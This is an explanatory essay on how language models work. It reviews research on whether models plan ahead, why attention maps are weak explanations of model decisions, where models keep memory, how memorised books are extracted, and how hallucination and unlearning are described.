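A model trained to predict the next token doesn't always plan ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way struggle with a puzzle called path-star. The model receives a map on which several paths lead out from a centre, and has to write the route to a named endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires looking ahead to see which path ends in the right place. But training supplies the correct first step, and the model can do well on the rest by following the path, so it learns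 this shortcut and never learns to look ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on the next token did compute ahead on tasks that required it, but that on other tasks the computation covered little more than the next few tokens. Finding out whether a given model plans therefore requires experiments that examine its internal computation.

### Tracing a rhyme

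Rhyme is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the end of the line before. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced the same line by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it, or by writing without a planned ending and finding a rhyme at the last moment.

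To tell them apart, the researchers needed to know what the activations represented at each point. They considered the model's own neurons too tangled to interpret one by one, so they trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers. The substitute approximates those layers' output using 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature gets its label from the texts that activate it most strongly. One responds to rabbits, for instance, and another to words with a certain rhyme.

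For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model with the substitute in place, copied the original attention weights, and added a correction for the substitute's errors. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. They cut the resulting map of influences, called an attribution graph, down to its main parts and grouped these by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model.

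Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line-break token, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

Changing those features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and worded the rest of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end on "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same edit at any other token had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. On the map for the word "like", the "rabbit" features raised the probability of a comparison, which could then end with "rabbit".

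The team then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line on that word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% figure measures how often the model uses an added feature, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

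Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from those successes. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attends where it does. Anthropic was less cautious in its public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. It wrote that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", without a "sometimes", although the distance in the couplet was one short line.

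Even so, one clear case is enough to refute the "cannot" claim, and this one is supported by changes to the real model's output as well as by the map.

A different method later gave a similar result on a much larger model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into the activation. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, replacing rabbit with mouse, habit with house and carrots with cheese, and converted the difference into a change to the model's activations. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The descriptions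 can also be false. The one for this couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

### Which models look ahead, and how far

Evidence from open models is mixed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The same model did plan ahead in some programming tasks. While writing code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because a "1" was going to follow several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

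In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and drew a much broader conclusion, calling implicit planning universal. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference between a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with the other. They then added that difference to the activations while the model processed a new first line. The second line usually took the new rhyme, and its earlier words changed too. In one example, the edit changed a line about soaring "above where true joy will sing" to one about soaring "above bathed in a golden light".

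How far these results conflict depends on where the edit is made. Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme in all 23 models by editing the last word of the first line. But the next line has to rhyme with that word, so the edit may work much like changing the prompt. Editing the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places directly. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one line into the other. The table shows how often the model then wrote a second line that rhymed with the last word of the line the activations came from.

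| Model | Activations copied at the rhyme word | Activations copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses a rhyme stored at the line break, as Claude appears to. The other models go back to the rhyme word when they produce the rhyme. Ma and Rui used five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 67% and the rest is too large to be due to chance. They could also decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of all three families, including the two that don't use it there. Finding information about a later word inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model plans.

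Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made the errors more frequent. In couplets, they could steer the larger Qwen models to a new rhyme, but the rest of the line did not prepare for it any better than the original line had. Maar and colleagues used a different test and found such preparation in every model. They removed the couplet's first line and final word, had the model supply that word again, and got the intended rhyme more often than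 chance. Researchers still disagree about whether small models prepare for a rhyme.

Planning is harder to detect in longer texts. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues had four open models write 2,000 stories, then tried to predict from the activations what kinds of events would follow, such as a change in a character's feelings or in a relationship. Their predictions beat base rates for at least four events ahead. But beyond the next event, the activations gave no clear advantage over predictors that used only the text so far. If a story has just put two rivals in a lift together, anyone can guess that they will quarrel, whether or not the model has planned it. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder may itself have learned to reconstruct the future event from other information.

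On this evidence, some models compute a coming word in advance and write towards it, over distances from one word to about a line. Hanna and Ameisen found that this ability grows with model size, so a negative result for a model with two billion weights may not hold for the largest models. A planned rhyme also does not show that a model can pursue a hidden goal through a long task.

### Text that does not grow from left to right

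Some language models, called diffusion models, can write words out of order. A diffusion model typically starts with a stretch of blank positions and computes probabilities for all of them together. It fills in the most probable tokens, then repeats the process for the remaining blanks, so the end of a sentence may appear before the middle. Some versions can also replace tokens they have already chosen. Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells one called Mercury. Other diffusion models write blocks of tokens in order but can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

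Many of the language models that write by filling in blanks are transformers. Their developers drop the rule that each position can use only earlier positions, so the model can use the text on both sides of a blank to fill it. Writing from left to right is therefore a common way to use a transformer, but not a necessary one. For these models, "it predicts the next word" would have to become "it fills in missing words". The premise of "it cannot plan, because it writes one word at a time" is true of left-to-right models but not of these. A law that defined language models by next-word prediction could leave these systems out, although a user might notice no difference except speed.

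## Attention

"Attention" is the technical name of an operation inside the transformer, so people are less likely to treat it as a metaphor than they are "reading" or "autocomplete". When an engineer says that a model "attended to" a word, the engineer is reporting a number, but a judge will probably take this to mean that the model noticed the word and found it important.

### One word, millions of averages

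Attention in the everyday sense is scarce. Someone listening to a phone call misses the conversation at the table. People direct their attention, usually to what seems important, and are aware of what they are attending to.

In a transformer, each attention head computes a weighted average at every token position. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and these 16,128 heads compute about 16 million averages for a thousand-token prompt. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the design doesn't single out any of them as the model's focus.

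Attention in a transformer is only partly scarce, unlike human attention. The weights in one head add up to one, so a larger weight for one position leaves less for the others. But the other 127 heads in the layer may put their weight elsewhere, so one head attending to page 3 of a contract doesn't show that the model neglected page 30. Nobody directs the weights the way a person directs their attention. Writing "pay attention to clause 7" in a prompt may well help, but it works by adding tokens that change the later vectors, as any other sentence would. The name "attention" is also no evidence that the model is aware of anything, since the arithmetic would be the same under another name.

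The inference most likely to do harm is "the model attended to X, so X caused the answer". Suppose a bank shows a regulator an attention heat map of a refused loan application, with "missed payment" in dark red and the postcode almost white. The regulator may conclude that the missed payment caused the refusal and that the postcode played no part. Neither conclusion follows from the map. Researchers have made the same inference. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes attention methods as identifying the parts of an image that most influence an AI's decision, and gives the example of a system that writes reports on medical images.

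### Why a heavy weight can have little effect

A weight determines what share of a value the model moves, but the value may be tiny. In the worked example for "The capital of France is", "France" had 84% of the weight and a value of (0, 10). If its value were (0, 0.1) and the weights stayed the same, the output would be about (1.35, 0.29), and "France" would have contributed only 0.08 to the second number. A heat map of the weights would look the same in both cases.

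A vector with a small attention weight can also contribute more than one with a large weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Direction matters too, because vectors that point in similar directions reinforce each other and opposite ones cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that combines the weight with the length and direction of each value vector.

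The attention heads in BERT, an early Google language model, put large weights on the tokens that separate sentences, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This may be because the vectors those weights multiply are small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) attributes such seemingly contradictory results to analyses that ignore the size of these vectors.

Even a perfect measure of one head's output would leave two problems. A heat map prints each weight over a word, but after the first layer the vector at that position may already contain information from earlier words, so a head with a heavy weight on "payment" could be moving information about the lender's name. The head's output is also only one of many additions to the running vector, and later layers can amplify or cancel it.

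The Russia and Japan experiment shows how an attention map could mislead. In Gemma-3-4B, swapping the vector at the country's position had no effect on the answer from layer 22 on. If a head in layer 25 put nearly all its weight on "Russia", the map would look very convincing, but the information the head moved from that position could hardly have decided the answer.

### The first token gets most of the weight

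In large models, much of the attention goes to what researchers call an attention sink, a token with no bearing on the question. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured how many heads give the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. Across 170 prompts, 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B did so, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

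The first token is often a standard marker for the start of a text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention in a left-to-right model can't bring information from later tokens into the first position. The marker's vectors are therefore the same for every prompt and can't contain anything about a particular loan application.

Heads use the sink because their weights have to add up to one even when they have nothing useful to move. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the start marker. The marker's value is the smallest of those they plotted, so the head adds almost nothing to the running vector despite the large weight.

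Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing, which slows the tendency of repeated averaging to make the vectors at different positions more and more alike. To test the idea, they made small changes to a prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. Without the start marker, the change disturbed the vectors at other positions much more. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found that sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens but became common with longer texts.

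The marker can still be essential to the model. When the researchers removed it from a small model that had always had it in training, the sink disappeared and performance collapsed, with the average penalty per token rising from 2.69 to 7.56. But the marker doesn't explain why one applicant got a different answer from another. Sinks may do more in models that also process images. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks in those models encode global information that shapes the output.

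### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

Researchers argued about attention maps before large language models were in common use. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly tested an older type of network, which processes a text word by word in both directions and then applies attention once, just before the output. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

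Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is left out, and how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's input. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the weights' average agreement with the sensitivity measure was between 0.08 and 0.47 on the classification tasks. In a simpler network that encoded each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspected that the older networks had mixed information from the whole text into each position, so the weight on a position no longer applied to that word alone.

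The second test kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights heavily favoured "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" gave essentially the same verdict. Shuffling the weights at random also changed the output very little in many cases. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from patients' notes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the result.

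In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first test but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had created new weights for each text separately without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative doesn't make the original false.

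"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests. The first gave every word the same attention weight. On three of six tasks the network did almost as well as before, so those tasks provide little evidence for or against attention as an explanation. The second retrained the network from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance, and on the diabetes task they varied a good deal.

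For the third test, they put the learned attention weights into a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. For the fourth, they trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's, then tried those weights in the simple model too. The table gives the simple model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

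| Weights in the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| From the original network | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The original weights clearly identify useful words, while the alternatives mostly do not. But a word can be useful to a second model without having caused the first one's answer. The fourth test also confirmed that a trained network can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, though the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they cautioned researchers against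 looking for the one true explanation in attention weights.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that an attention map often fails to identify what the output depended on, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. Someone who was denied a loan needs an explanation that reflects how the model actually reached its output, and both papers advise caution about using attention for that purpose.

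In 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room* asked why attention should be used to rank the importance of words when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They still concluded that attention maps did not work as explanations that increase trust and reliance.

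Neither of the 2019 papers tested a modern language model, where the case for attention maps looks even weaker. The older networks had one set of attention weights to display. Llama 3.1 405B has thousands for every position, and averaging them would mostly show attention to the first token.

### How researchers trace influence now

Researchers now mostly trace influence by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. The simplest way is to edit the prompt and run it again. If the bank changes only the postcode and the model then recommends approval, the postcode made a difference in that case. This test doesn't require looking inside the model, so it also works on closed models.

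Sensitivity measures estimate the effect of very small changes to all the words at once. They take little compute, but the estimate may not hold for a realistic change, such as a different postcode. Patching replaces activations instead of words, as in the Russia and Japan experiment, and can show where in the model a piece of information matters. Attribution graphs, like those for the rhyming couplet, map a whole chain of influences, but they can't show why an attention head put its weight where it did.

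The results of all these tests depend on which change the tester makes. If an applicant has missed two payments and either is enough for a refusal, deleting one doesn't change the decision, even though both counted against the applicant. Deleting a word can also leave an odd sentence, and the model may respond to the oddness rather than to the word's absence. One case is weak evidence about the next, so a regulator who wants to know whether postcodes affect lending needs to test many pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. The reasons a model gives when asked may not match its computation either.

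### What the law requires

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

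The Court of Justice added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and rerunning the whole system, including any threshold or filter that comes after the model. An attention map can't provide this information. It also doesn't describe the procedure actually applied, because it leaves out most of the computation and everything outside the model.

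Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right, to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, for instance in hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An employer could explain much of this without examining the model's internal workings, by recording what the model produced, who used it and what else they considered.

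For now, Article 86 has little practical effect. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it noted in slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody yet has duties under Article 86.

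### Who offers attention maps as explanations

Some vendors recommend attention maps for legal compliance. Deep Impact's *Explainable AI in Finance*, a consultancy's guide to the AI Act, lists them among the most important methods, along with two that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Standard Intelligence's *Explainability requirements* warns that raw attention weights may satisfy auditors but fail the people who operate the system or are affected by its decisions. Auditors who know about attention sinks should be even more sceptical of these weights.

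Other products described in terms of attention rely on better evidence. In 2023 the German company Aleph Alpha added a method called AtMan to its language models. The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* linked it to expected EU requirements and quoted the chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, on its use in law, healthcare and banking. Aleph Alpha explains in its documentation that AtMan suppresses parts of a prompt by manipulating attention, then measures how the probabilities of the answer change. Because this is an experiment on the model, it can support claims about how parts of the prompt influence the answer, which a heat map of attention weights can't.

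A limited search found no court or regulator that has offered or accepted an attention map as an explanation. The metaphor appears in commercial compliance advice, but any effect on regulation is undocumented.

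## Memory: what a model keeps and where

A chatbot can quote a novel, refer back to a question from five minutes ago and greet a user by name after a month. People call all of this memory, but the novel comes from the weights, the question from the context window and the name from a database the company runs. Engineers also use the word for the KV cache, the model's stored keys and values.

| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | Whether anyone can delete it |
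|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | As long as anyone keeps a copy of the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public, but the numbers don't reveal whose text shaped them | Not item by item; the sure way is to retrain without the text |
| Context window | One conversation, though the company may keep the transcript | It is ordinary text; the user sees most of it, but often not the developer's instructions | Yes, like any text |
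| KV cache | From seconds to however long the company stores it | Only whoever runs the model | Yes, and the model loses only time |
| Product notes about a user | Until the user or the company removes them | The company, and the user if the product shows them | Yes, like any database record, if the company also finds the copies |

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about a diagnosis and later asks the company to delete it. The company can erase the transcript, the note and the cached file as it would an email, but only if it finds them all. If it erases the transcript but not the cache, numbers computed from the diagnosis stay on its disks. Researchers have decoded countries and upcoming rhymes from activations, so a saved cache might reveal something too. Notes can also leave traces. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of deletion methods, reports that the stored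 memories of AI agents can leave behind derived data from which deleted content can be recovered.

If the company trains its next model on stored chats, the diagnosis can also end up in that model's weights, where no one can delete it the way they would delete an email.

### Why the weights are not a database

A model such as Llama 3.1 70B uses nearly all of its 70 billion numbers to compute every token, whatever the subject, so changing some of them to alter one fact can alter others. A database keeps each fact in a record, and a clerk can find, correct or delete one record without touching the others. The model has no such record for Poland, although a database was the most popular picture of a chatbot in the Searchlight poll.

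Researchers have traced roughly how models retrieve a fact from their weights. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract an attribute, such as the singer of a song, and move it to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2, the feed-forward step that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing", so the weights in that step encode a link between country and capital that many countries share.

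A model can also give an answer that it has never stored. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A database with a stored answer about Dallas would have kept returning "Austin".

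### Whole books in the weights

The opposite picture is that a model keeps only general patterns. AI companies facing copyright suits have argued that their models contain "statistical correlations" rather than copies of books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how far this claim is true.

Memorisation concerns what a model's weights encode, while extraction concerns what the model outputs. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage from its training data, its weights must have encoded that passage, but they may also encode passages that the model fails to produce.

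The researchers took 50 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right, so even p = 1% is far too high for coincidence. Cooper and colleagues repeated the calculation about every ten characters through each book. The table shows how much of two novels they could extract at different minimum probabilities. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors suing Meta.

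| Model | Book | p at least 50% | p at least 10% | p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43% | 75% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4% | 15% | 25% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
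| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that it generated nearly the entire text from only the first line of chapter one. The output scored 0.992 for word-level similarity with the original, where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The model had also memorised almost all of *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*. But the largest models had memorised little or nothing of most books, and Pythia had memorised almost nothing of *Harry Potter* although its training data included the book. So neither side in the lawsuits can say much about a particular book without testing that book on that model.

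"Statistical correlations" accurately describes what the weights encode, but it doesn't rule out a copy. When the correlation between one stretch of a novel and the next is strong enough to regenerate the novel, the correlations contain the text. Courts have disagreed on whether that makes the weights a copy under the law.

Commercial chatbots can output long passages from books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short opening from a book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

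| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each row comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures only what the product released, and its weights may encode much more. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright, but most of their runs on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models had finished training, and the first step of the procedure failed on all four models.

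Percentages like these depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the paper counted any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The paper also pooled matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up by chance in that much text. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, which could give away its wording. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did find some continuous passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. Cooper wrote the critique because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

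### A storage estimate

A model is much smaller than its training text, but the difference in size doesn't prove that the model can't contain any books, though people sometimes claim it does.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information. They calculated how many of those bits each trained model had stored, and added more data until the total stopped rising.

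One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.66 bits per parameter. The average across 16 model sizes was 3.51 at the usual 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so Morris and colleagues' headline figure of 3.6 is a fair summary of their own tests. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it gives:

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 252 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 31.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

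Morris and colleagues put the training data of a smaller Llama 3 model at 15 trillion tokens, and the estimate here assumes the same for the 70-billion-parameter version. Their figure of around 7 terabytes for the size of that data looks about ten times too low, because it allows only half a byte per token. Fifty tokens make 37 or 38 words, and a word with its space takes about six bytes, so a token takes about 4.5 bytes and the whole text about 67 terabytes. The 70-billion-parameter model's capacity is roughly 1/2,100 of that.

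Text compresses well, which helps the model somewhat. Assuming, reasonably, that an average token needs 3 bits once a good model has predicted what it can, the weights have room for about one token in 180. That average could mean the model keeps a little information about every text, or that it keeps one text in 180 whole and nothing of the rest.

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or 480 kilobytes of plain text. Even uncompressed, it would fill only about 1/65,000 of the 31.5 gigabytes. The model easily has room for the book, but that doesn't explain why it keeps this one and not *Sandman Slim*.

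The reason is probably repetition. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that passage more probable. Copies and quotations of very popular books are all over the internet. Cooper and colleagues chose popular books partly because they expected this effect, though they did not count the copies.

Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had not been trained on. The claim that a model "keeps only general patterns" may therefore be about right for an ordinary web page that appeared once, but it is wrong for a bestseller.

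The 31.5 gigabytes is a rough figure. The largest model in the random-text tests had about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500. Those models also trained on the same data many times, while large models usually repeat their data much less. And a model trained on real text also uses its weights for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it can do, which leaves less capacity for storing passages.

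Other methods give different estimates of bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2, based on made-up facts, which would mean 17.5 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 with random labels, which would mean 7 gigabytes. Even at 7 gigabytes, the Harry Potter book would fit more than 14,000 times over. The estimate is enough to refute the claim that there's no room for a book, but a court can't use it to determine whether a particular book is in the model.

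### "Hallucination"

When a chatbot invents a court case, most people call it a hallucination. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that the word implies the system normally perceives the truth and has temporarily lapsed. Sinha says a model performs "the exact same operation" when it outputs a fabricated fact as when it outputs a real one. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also says that nothing in the process checks for truth. It argues for "bullshit" instead, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true.

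Sinha's claim correctly describes the arithmetic. The model multiplies by the same matrices and applies the same softmax whether its answer is true or false. But the activations can be very different, and researchers have found differences in them that are related to whether the model makes something up.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got everything wrong. They found one feature active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another active almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

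These features affect the answer. The chat version of the smallest model already declined some questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, it made up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had found the features in the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training seems to have taught the model to use a signal it already had.

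Anthropic found something similar in Claude, where declining to answer is the default and features for familiar names switch it off. When researchers artificially activated those features, Claude answered that an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when a name activates the features but the model has stored little else about the person. Researchers can therefore identify a cause for this kind of error that is absent when Claude correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan.

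But these signals don't detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whom the training data often mentions together with Chicago. That association can lead a model to state that Obama studied in Chicago, which the paper treats as true (a simplification), or that he was born there, which is false. The researchers asked two small open models more than 12,000 factual questions. They sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question, which they measured by blocking attention to the name and recording how much the output changed.

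Wrong answers that drew on a strong association looked almost the same inside the model as correct ones. Methods for detecting errors from the Llama model's activations scored 0.48–0.69 on these answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.86–0.93 on wrong answers with little connection to the name. When trained to decline, the model learned to do so for 82% of the wrong answers with little connection to the name, but only 33% of those that drew on a strong association.

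So Sinha's claim is close to the truth for Obama and Chicago but misleading for Wilson Brown. In the Llama model, the second kind of error was about five times as common overall, but the first, harder kind became more frequent for well-known subjects, which people may ask about more often.

A model may guess even if it carries some signal that it lacks an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training and grading. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing, as a student would in an exam. They propose changing how the main benchmarks score uncertain answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it, which is a problem for specialised fields like medicine and law.

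The word used for a chatbot's false answers can matter to a buyer. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional fault in a system that otherwise perceives the facts, so a court administrator might expect the next update to fix it. "Bullshit" avoids that mistake but suggests that the model has no internal sign of when it doesn't know something, so the administrator might not ask how often the product declines to answer. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both terms, along with "confabulation", because all three compare the software to a human mind. "It made up an answer" still makes that comparison a little, but it is just as short and assumes less about the cause of the error, and "wrong guess" would work as well.

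Another concern in Scientific American is that "hallucination" shifts blame from the people who build and use chatbots. That seems plausible, though the article offers no evidence for this. A lawyer who cites an invented case is responsible for not checking it, whatever anyone calls the error.

### What unlearning removes

"Machine unlearning" is the usual name for attempts to remove something from a trained model. Like "memory", the term implies more than most of the methods achieve.

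Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for cases where the developer specifies the texts to remove and the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without them. Developers could achieve this by retraining the model without those texts, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls that prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters.

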